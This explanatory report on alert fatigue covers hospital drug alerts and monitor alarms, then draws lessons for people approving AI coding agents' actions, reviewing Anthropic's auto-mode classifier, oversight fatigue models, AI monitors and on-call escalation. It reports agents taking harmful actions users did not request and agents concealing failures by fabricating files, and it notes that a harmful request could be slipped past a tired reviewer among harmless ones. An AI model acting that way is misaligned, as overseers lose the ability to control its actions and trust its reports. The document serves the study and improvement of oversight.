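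Prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. A single combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced almost half of the alerts. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations, so they hadn't stopped listening to warnings in general.

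*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode alerts most often. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, but the rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to separate the causes of alert fatigue. The records included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

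Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, but the number of patients or visits they handled made no difference to how often they accepted reminders. If the 30% drop held for each of three additional reminders, the acceptance rate would fall by about two-thirds (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder, they overrode 87.9% of the repeats.

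This looks like discounting, since doctors rarely learn anything new from a repeated reminder. The alerts themselves could also be overloading them. Ancker and colleagues couldn't review a million alerts by hand, so they don't know which overrides were mistakes. Clinicians who received more reminders may also have had sicker patients, whose needs left less time for routine care.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of habituation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. But these clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been habituated before the study began. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50%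 to 35% over 36 weeks, so habituation may be real even if it doesn't explain most overrides.

People can also discount alerts without feeling tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said that staff didn't rely on the alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A team that asks overseers how tired they are of prompts could miss those who have stopped reading them.

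### Monitor alarms

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. According to figures cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient each day, or one every 105 seconds, and more than 80% need no action.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* used video cameras to measure how nurses respond. The researchers filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward required action. The researchers then modelled how long nurses took to reach a potentially critical alarm when nobody was in the room:

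| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, most of the slowing was among the slowest responses. The median response time in the raw data was shorter after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). But a quarter of responses took at least 57.6 minutes in the busiest group, compared with at least 17.8 minutes in the quietest. An agent whose requests were answered like the busiest group's alarms would typically get a response in about 8 minutes, but would miss a 50-minute deadline more than a quarter of the time.

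The study was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how much other work the nurses had. A nurse may also know that a particular child sets off the monitor by wriggling, in which case a slow response may be sensible.

A later study at a children's hospital found that nurses still hurried to the most serious alarms despite hearing many needless ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time* reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, and that nurses typically took 10.4 minutes to respond. They took 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which would roughly triple them after eight hours. That rise fits tiredness or overload better than discounting.

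### What happened when hospitals changed their alerts

If people stop responding because of false alarms, removing the false alarms should get them to respond again. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) tested this at a Baltimore hospital that began showing doctors only the severe drug interaction alerts. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that staff cancelled in response rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

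This is a small gain, and it may not reflect any change in attention. Among orders with a single alert, staff accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change (2.1%) and 175 of 4,461 afterwards (3.9%). The researchers couldn't tell which of the earlier alerts were severe. If 175 of the 398 accepted alerts were severe, staff treated severe alerts much as before, and the rate rose only because the milder alerts had gone. The hospital had also hoped that staff would pay more attention to other kinds of alert, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

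Making severe alerts look and behave differently seems to work better. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug-checking service. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other displayed them all alike. Staff accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%. The 100% is partly due to the software, which used "hard stops" for these alerts instead of just more prominent warnings. The rates for moderate alerts (29% and 10%) are better evidence about attention, although the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

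*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, from August 2026, found a similar pattern at a specialty hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. An agent that sends a question as a reminder, the lowest tier, should assume that nobody will act on it.

No remedy has strong evidence to support it yet. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, notes that alert tiers, required explanations for overrides and automatic suppression of alerts have each proved feasible only in single-site studies. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, and some nurses had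 deliberately turned the alarms off.

### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct evidence about people who oversee agents. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts things into categories) checks the agent's risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic compared this classifier with human reviewers before making auto mode the default in August.

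A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment and approved or refused Claude Code's commands. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The software never ran that command, so approving it did no harm.

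The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance didn't change with session length.

Repetition within the session can't be the main reason people did so badly. Their catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points, but they were already missing 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Some may have learned to click through prompts in their ordinary work, and others may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt, so people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw the dangerous one early.

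The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful. They couldn't lose their own code or customers, and because they were paid, they had a reason to finish quickly. An engineer who would have to explain the deleted accounts to her manager might read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

The comparison also measures only how many dangerous commands each reviewer stopped. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for this experiment. Anthropic also benefits from the result, because it sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code submissions. In a blog post about the study, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval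 doesn't keep people safe, but notes that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Real engineers may be more careful than the testers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points. Even if engineers caught four times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would catch about 54%, still well below the classifier's rate.

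Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because the flagged sessions weren't a random sample and users chose their own mode, so riskier work may have been more common in one group.

### What approval rates can tell us

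Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. But if only 5 actions in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who refused exactly those 5 would approve 99.5%. A 97% approval rate could therefore come from careful reading, careless clicking or a mixture, and distinguishing them requires a test with commands known to be dangerous.

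When Claude instead presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan is therefore much more likely than an action prompt to need the user's input. This doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because they have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring another approach. If we count every rejection as a request that was worth making, plans have a PPV of 39% and action prompts 3%. In Getty's experiment, people still responded quickly when the PPV was 39%.

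Many users have responded to the prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. In practice, therefore, the alternative to auto mode is often no review.

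### A model in which more review is less safe

If each request makes people a little less careful, asking about everything could let more danger through than asking about some things. Emre Turan modelled this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026. In the model, a guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer, whose reliability depends on how many requests have already come in:

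*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

ℓ is the number of requests so far, *r* is the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

If the guard sends too few actions, dangerous ones go ahead without review. If it sends too many, they reach a tired reviewer who approves them. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions and found the share of dangerous actions that got through:

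| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For every capacity, sending everything was worse than sending about two-thirds. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The table shows what would happen if people tired this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

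The percentages also don't apply to ordinary work. Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. When two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, it makes sense to send a large share to a person. If only five in 1,000 were dangerous, the safest share to send would probably be far smaller.

Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how a real reviewer's catch rate falls, and the rates look much lower than those Turan assumed. Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, while Anthropic's testers started at about 17% and fell to 5%. Suppose an overseer catches 17% of dangerous actions in her first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks about all 1,000 actions, she catches about 0.3 of the 5 dangerous ones on average. If it asks only about the 54 that the detector flags, she catches about 0.7, even though the detector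 misses some. Asking less often more than doubles the number she catches, which is consistent with Turan's model, but she still misses more than four out of five. Someone could also exploit the falling catch rate to get a harmful request approved by burying it among harmless ones.

### Asking less, and asking about bigger things

The simplest remedy is to ask each question only once. Ancker and colleagues suggest that hospitals start by cutting repeated alerts about the same patient. Similarly, an agent could ask once whether it may delete temporary tables during a job, and remember the answer. But such permissions can accumulate. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) warn in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that each click on "always allow" quietly widens what an agent may do, and that existing products have no principled way to narrow it again. Permissions that expire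 when the job ends would limit this buildup.

Agents can also ask for approval of a whole plan. One plan may replace dozens of prompts, and the overseer sees it before the work starts, when they can still easily change the direction. But the shop's engineer might approve a plan that says "remove duplicate customers" without realising that this means permanently deleting accounts. The plan should list every irreversible step, and the agent should ask again before taking one that isn't listed.

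Tiers of urgency can help the overseer recognise the remaining requests, as they helped nurses recognise the alarm for a lethal heart rhythm. The highest tier should also require an explicit decision, because the hospitals' best results came from alerts that staff couldn't simply dismiss.

### Automated screening and the cases it hides

Automated screening can remove far more prompts than these measures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without a check. A classifier screens other actions with a fast filter, and if the filter flags a possible problem, the classifier reasons about the action more carefully before blocking it. A blocked agent usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

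The careful second stage greatly raises PPV, the share of alerts that are real. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together flagged only 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. At the measured rates, if 5 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, the fast filter would produce about 89 alerts, of which 5% would be real. The full system would produce about eight, and half of them would be real.

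The drawback of auto mode is that nobody sees the dangerous actions its classifier lets through. A person who gets a prompt for every action could stop them, but in Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But these testers approved nearly everything. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backwards for users who check each action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

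Wang, Li and Tian object more fundamentally that a model can only infer what the user wants from instructions that are often vague, while the user can say it directly. Of the 21 agent products they surveyed in April 2026, 15 asked users to approve actions as they came up, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Four months later, Anthropic made a classifier the default reviewer for most individual users and teams, but the objection still applies.

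Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In the database merge, the instruction to "reorganise the customer database" could easily lead to the same mistake. Anthropic also hides the results of the agent's commands from the classifier to protect it from manipulation, so the classifier wouldn't see that some of the supposed duplicates might be a father and son. The agent has seen those records and has a reason to ask. If it doesn't ask, the classifier may let the merge through without prompting the engineer.

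A team could look for dangerous actions that the classifier missed by checking a random sample of the actions it allowed. With the figures above, about one in 1,200 of those would be dangerous, so a sample of 100 would include one only about 8% of the time. Having a person read every irreversible action would be more efficient, and at Anthropic's rate of 0.8% would mean about eight requests per 1,000 actions. The person would have to review the merge before the command runs.

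## Giving the overseer enough context to decide

When the engineer opens the agent's request at 2:43, she hasn't looked at the database work for about two and a half hours. She could answer in seconds and still get it wrong, because she doesn't know what the agent has done or what she would be approving. This differs from the resumption lag on her own work because she remembers the meeting, at least roughly, but not the steps the agent took without her.

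### Situation awareness

Human factors researchers call the knowledge she lacks *situation awareness*. An overview by an engineering association, IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, credits the formal definition to Mica Endsley and describes three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what is likely to happen next. Suppose the merge covers 900 pairs of accounts. The three levels would then be:

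- **Perception:** the command will merge 900 pairs, and 20 of them match only on surname and address.
- **Comprehension:** those 20 pairs may be relatives, and the command permanently deletes one account from each pair.
- **Projection:** if she approves, some customers will find this evening that their accounts have gone.

A prompt that shows the exact command helps with perception at most. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness, and an engineer in a meeting has little of either to spare for the prompt.

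*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, argues that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves the operator to step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in takes more skill than usual, but skills fade without use. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly in an automated plant doesn't have that time and must decide with minimal information.

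The engineer has 17 minutes before the shop's slot closes, about as long as those operators spent just getting ready. But she only has to answer one question rather than take over the whole job, so a good message could give her much of what she needs.

### Why checking isn't enough

People can miss mistakes even when they have plenty of context. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with the requirements, the code and the agent in front of them. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 such tasks with usable results.

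The researchers measured oversight in three ways. *Perceived oversight* was how confident and thorough participants said they had been. *Behavioural oversight* was what they visibly did, such as inspecting code, running tests and questioning the agent. *Effective oversight* was whether they fixed the defect. The researchers also recorded gaze and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished success from failure.

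Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Whether they made their own checks was no better a guide, since they made at least one in 65 of the 71 tasks. Those who fixed a defect spent a smaller share of the time typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Whether a check could reveal the defect mattered more. One billing program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants tested a risk specific to the task in 40 cases and fixed the defect in 26 of them (65%). In the other 31 cases, they mostly made general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code, and fixed the defect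 in two (6%).

Some of this gap probably reflects skill. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, so telling beginners what to test might not raise their success rate to 65%. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

A recent failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If the pattern holds, overseers will be poorly prepared to catch an agent's first mistake after a long run of correct work.

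### Staying in touch while the agent works

An overseer could try to keep up with the agent throughout, instead of rebuilding the context when a request arrives. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about what they do during waits of up to several minutes. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, but people generally found the record of its work hard to follow. Eleven reported switching to other work, and some of them lost their focus.

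The researchers then built Sidecar, a side chat next to the main conversation with the agent. It lists choices the agent has made that the user's instructions left open, and suggests ideas to explore. Users can ask it questions without changing the agent's work. Sixteen people tried one task with Sidecar and one without. The ratings below are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
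|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent in other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| "My attention drifted away" | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| "I felt involved in what the AI was doing" | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| "I understood what the AI was doing" | 4.5 | 5.0 (not significant) |
| "I noticed choices the AI made" unasked | 5.0 | 6.0 (not significant) |

Sidecar clearly held people's attention, but the evidence that it improved their understanding is weaker. Six participants described discovering unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, when those decisions are easiest to correct. With only 16 people, the ratings could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The study didn't measure whether people made better decisions.

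The extra mental demand came partly from relating Sidecar's suggestions to the agent's work. Some were about steps too far ahead, and others were about the wrong part of the job. For example, a designer who didn't code received suggestions about algorithms. The typical wait was also little more than a minute, whereas an engineer in a long meeting can't follow a side chat, let alone one for each of several agents. But software could keep the same list of choices she didn't ask for while she is away and include the important ones in the agent's next request.

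### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". People keep their judgement sharp by doing the work themselves, so as an agent does more of it, they get less practice and their approvals become less careful. If developers train agents on those approvals, the training may reward plans and summaries that are easy to approve, which would encourage even less scrutiny.

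The direct evidence covers only part of this chain. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one company. The developers struggled to review code that agents had written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues also cite personal accounts of boredom and approval fatigue. This evidence suggests that people take shortcuts when they oversee agents, but it doesn't show that the same people used to do better.

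The evidence of decline over time comes from other settings. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot, and research on older kinds of automation. The colonoscopy study seems the closest comparison, because a doctor who gets worse at spotting abnormalities also gets worse at checking the AI. An engineer who stops writing database code could likewise lose her ability to check an agent. But Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility, and they cite no study that followed people overseeing agents for months and tested them before and after.

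*Looks Fine to Me* gives mixed support to the idea that using agents quickly erodes judgement. Participants with more experience of agents were no worse at fixing silent defects, but this is weak evidence against a decline because the study had only 36 participants, who reported their own experience. Programming skill did predict success, so anyone who lost that skill would probably become a worse overseer.

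Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent's overseer has to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way, whereas people can evaluate a search result before they use it. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. At the shop, the engineer could occasionally sort some duplicate accounts by hand.

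### What a good request contains

A bare approval prompt for the merge might read "Allow merge_customers --delete-originals?", with buttons for yes and no. It doesn't mention the deadline or the possible relatives. A fuller request could have seven parts:

| Part | In the database case | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needed | Merge all 900 pairs, merge only the 880 clear ones, or merge none today? | Some user comments |
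| Deadline | Answer by 3:00. Allow about ten minutes. | Proposal |
| What happens on silence | Without an answer, no accounts change and the merge waits until tomorrow. | Proposal |
| What the agent has done | The new tables are in place and their tests pass. No accounts have changed yet. | Mixed evidence |
| What she can undo | You can reverse the table changes. You can't restore deleted accounts. | Theory and self-reports |
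| Strongest reason to refuse | In 20 pairs, only the surname and address match. They may be relatives. | Indirect evidence |
| Where to check | Compare the first names and order histories of those 20 pairs in the original records (link). | Indirect evidence |

The message is under 100 words, so the engineer could read it in less than half a minute.

The support for offering a choice comes from three studies of 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). In the first, four participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent called them back to approve an action. Here, the option of merging only the clear pairs lets the engineer avoid judging all 20 doubtful pairs in the eight minutes she has for understanding the request, which would leave her 24 seconds for each.

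None of these studies tested the effect of stating the deadline or what will happen if no one replies, but the engineer needs both to judge whether she can safely stay in her meeting.

An agent should describe what it has done briefly. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people different summaries of an agent's work and asked whether its answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process had looked reasonable. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain some of the gap, and some people found the list confusing without the surrounding context.

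Telling the engineer what she can't undo should help her foresee the consequences. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also said they check more carefully when the stakes are high, though people don't always do what they say they do.

The reason to refuse shows the engineer that the merge assumes two people with the same surname and address are the same customer. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest asking overseers, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The results with lists of assumptions somewhat support this. The pointer to the records should help her make a specific check instead of a general one, the difference that separated 65% from 6% in *Looks Fine to Me*. But those participants chose their own checks, so a pointer from the agent might work less well. It could also draw her attention away from a problem among the other 880 pairs.

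Overseers with better information don't always make better decisions. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an improved display of requirements and assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### When the agent's summary steers the answer

The agent that writes the request is describing its own work. If it hadn't noticed that some pairs might be relatives, its message would describe 900 clear duplicates and give no good reason to refuse. The engineer might then find the message more reassuring than the bare prompt.

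An agent's report can mislead the overseer without any intent to deceive. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to an online food order and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files.

One remedy is to take facts from a source the agent doesn't control. The software that runs the agent's commands can keep its own log, and the database can count how many accounts the merge would delete. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against such raw logs. This would catch a false claim that no accounts had changed, but not the mistake about relatives, because a log can accurately record a merge that rests on a bad assumption. The engineer also has no time to read two hours of commands.

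A separate AI monitor could read them for her. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could identify the choices a user should verify and locate the evidence. Part of the test uses real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor sees only what happened before the objection. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session risks deleting data the user wanted to keep, which is much like the merge.

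The researchers also built a tool that sorts the agent's record into related activities and links each one to its source. The tool improved most of the monitors' scores, but on the real sessions no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure. Newer models may do better. For now, a monitor's warning is worth adding to the request, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that the merge is safe.

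The engineer can also form her own view before she sees the agent's, which Mitchell and colleagues call *pre-commitment*. The agent could show her the records for one doubtful pair of accounts, ask whether they belong to one customer or two, and only then present the options. Better still, she could settle the matter at noon by telling the agent to treat accounts as duplicates only if the email addresses match. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers already set limits on agents before giving them work. But pre-commitment takes extra effort, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

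None of these studies compared the seven-part message with a bare prompt for someone arriving from other work. A team could do so by planting harmless fake requests that the overseer ought to refuse, a method already used in airport baggage screening. Suppose people refused 13.6% of them with the bare prompt, like the testers in Anthropic's study. The team would need about 134 fake requests with each version of the message to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level. At one a week, a single engineer would take more than five years to answer them all. The drawback of sending them faster is that, as Bainbridge warned, operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

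## Acknowledgements, retries and what the agent does while it waits

Even a well-written request is useless if nobody reads it before 3:00. In the worked example, the agent sends one notification to one phone and waits. Companies that run websites need a more dependable method, because a site can fail at any hour. They keep engineers *on call*, meaning that each engineer agrees to be reachable for a certain period and to deal with urgent faults. If the engineer on call doesn't respond, the alerting software tries someone else.

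With the same method, the shop's request might go like this:

| Time | What happens | Part of the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 2:12 | The agent marks the request urgent, gives the 3:00 deadline and addresses it to whoever is on call for the database | Severity, deadline and role |
| 2:12 | The engineer's phone receives a push notification and confirms this to the alerting software | Delivery receipt |
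| 2:13 to 2:16 | The software phones her once a minute, and she doesn't pick up | Timed retries on a second channel |
| 2:17 | The software alerts a colleague, who is her backup | Second person |
| 2:19 | He presses a button to take on the request | Human acknowledgement |
| 2:35 | He approves the merge for the 880 clear pairs only | Decision |
| 2:36 | The agent confirms his decision, and the software withdraws the request from her phone | Closure |

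Without the last step, the engineer might come out of her meeting at 3:00 and answer a question that her colleague settled long before.

The severity label should reflect how soon someone has to respond. Bob, an AI agent that operates a cloud service with no real customers yet, describes rules of this kind in *When to Page the Human* (2026). For irreversible or customer-impacting problems, such as a data leak, Bob would text the responsible human, Erik, at any hour. For repeated faults that someone can reverse, it would try email and chat first, then text Erik if he didn't acknowledge them within 15 minutes. Bob couldn't yet send text messages when it wrote this, so the rules are an untested design.

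A wrong urgency label can keep a request from escalating. PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, lets its customers mark incidents as high or low urgency. Its *Configurable Service Settings* says that a low-urgency incident doesn't move on to the next person if nobody acknowledges it. If the agent marked the merge as low urgency, the request would stay with an engineer who isn't looking.

### Receipts and acknowledgements

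The delivery receipt at 2:12 shows only that the alert reached the engineer's phone. The software would get the same receipt if the phone were in a coat in another room. A read receipt is better evidence that she saw the request, but she could have opened the chat to look at something else and missed it.

Even a reply doesn't prove that anyone read the message. *The OOO Auto-Reply Your Agent Did Not Read*, on tianpan.co, gives the example of an agent that contacts someone who is away for a week. The agent gets an automatic out-of-office reply, thanks the sender and asks again, because the reply didn't contain the answer it needed. By the time anyone notices, the thread is sixty messages long. Software that checks calendars and out-of-office settings before choosing a recipient would avoid this. So would addressing the request to a role, such as "database on call", and looking up the person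 only when the alert goes out. If the agent's instructions contain a name instead, it will keep contacting that person after she has changed teams.

An *acknowledgement* is a person's confirmation that she has seen the request and taken it on. Bob's design uses a looser definition. It accepts replies by email, chat or text, but it can also accept a presence sensor's report that Erik has moved between zones, which would show that he is awake but not that he has read anything. Bob had left the sensor option switched off.

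In PagerDuty, the person who acknowledges an incident takes ownership of it, and the software stops contacting anyone else. A hasty acknowledgement is therefore dangerous. If the engineer's colleague presses the button at 2:19 to stop the ringing and goes back to lunch, nobody else will be alerted about the merge. PagerDuty can send a new alert if an acknowledged incident remains unresolved, but this setting is off by default. *Repeating acknowledged escalations*, from the documentation of the alerting company incident.io, describes a similar option that restarts the escalation chain.

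Bob decided against such reminders. If Erik acknowledges a serious incident but hasn't started on it after an hour, Bob notes this in its records and doesn't contact him again, because repeated alerts would encourage him to acknowledge them just to stop the noise. But he has that incentive anyway, and it's stronger if one reply stops the alerts for good. For a request with a deadline, a reminder seems clearly better. The agent could ask whoever acknowledges the request when they will decide, and restart the chain if they haven't decided by then.

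### How long to wait for each person

By default, PagerDuty gives each person 30 minutes to acknowledge an alert before it alerts the next person (*Escalation Policy Basics*). Customers can shorten this to as little as one minute, or three minutes for a step that alerts several people at once. PagerDuty's *Being On-Call* advises on-call teams to use five minutes, because someone who can't acknowledge an alert by then probably can't deal with it. It recommends starting with a push notification and an email, then phoning or texting every minute. The support operations team at GitLab, a developer software company, uses ten minutes.

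Google's *Being On-Call* relates the response time limit to the harm a delay would cause. Engineers there typically have five minutes to respond for highly time-critical services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. A service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so a 30-minute response would use more than twice that allowance.

PagerDuty's default would be too slow for the merge. The software would alert the engineer at 2:12, her colleague at 2:42 and a third person at 3:12, after the slot had closed. Understanding the request, deciding and returning the answer take 12 minutes in the worked example, so the colleague would have to open it by 2:48. With five-minute limits, the software would finish trying all three people by 2:27. It could then try them all again by 2:42 and still leave time for a decision.

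An escalation chain can also end without anyone taking on the request. PagerDuty repeats the chain up to nine times, then stops sending notifications and leaves the incident assigned to the last person. In PagerTree's *Escalation Policies*, the alert becomes "dropped". Bob stops after three alerts about the same incident in 24 hours and raises a separate alarm about the escalation system. This limit keeps a faulty program from sending alerts endlessly. When a chain ends, the software should notify the agent that nobody has taken on the request, because the agent can't otherwise distinguish an abandoned request from one that somebody is considering.

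On-call work differs from supervising agents in two ways that make these chains harder to copy. First, on-call rotations need many people. Google calculates that a single site needs at least eight engineers to keep two on call around the clock if each spends no more than a quarter of their time on call. A small company doesn't have eight database engineers, though it may need fewer if it only runs its agents during office hours.

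A backup may also be easy to reach but unable to make the decision. At GOV.UK, the British government's website, urgent alerts go to a primary engineer, then a secondary engineer, then a member of the programme team who might not be technical, according to the site's guide *PagerDuty*. That person can find help when the site is down, but might not know whether two customers are father and son.

### What more people can achieve

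Suppose that each of three people would answer within five minutes with probability 0.6, and that the software tries them one after another. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one answers within 15 minutes is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that something makes all three unreachable at once. The chain can then work only in the other 90% of cases:

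0.9 × 0.936 ≈ 0.84

The shared cause limits what any number of people can achieve:

| People in the chain | Independent failures | With a 10% chance that all are unreachable together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
| 2 | 84% | 76% |
| 3 | 94% | 84% |
| 4 | 97% | 88% |
| Any number | Up to 100% | Up to 90% |

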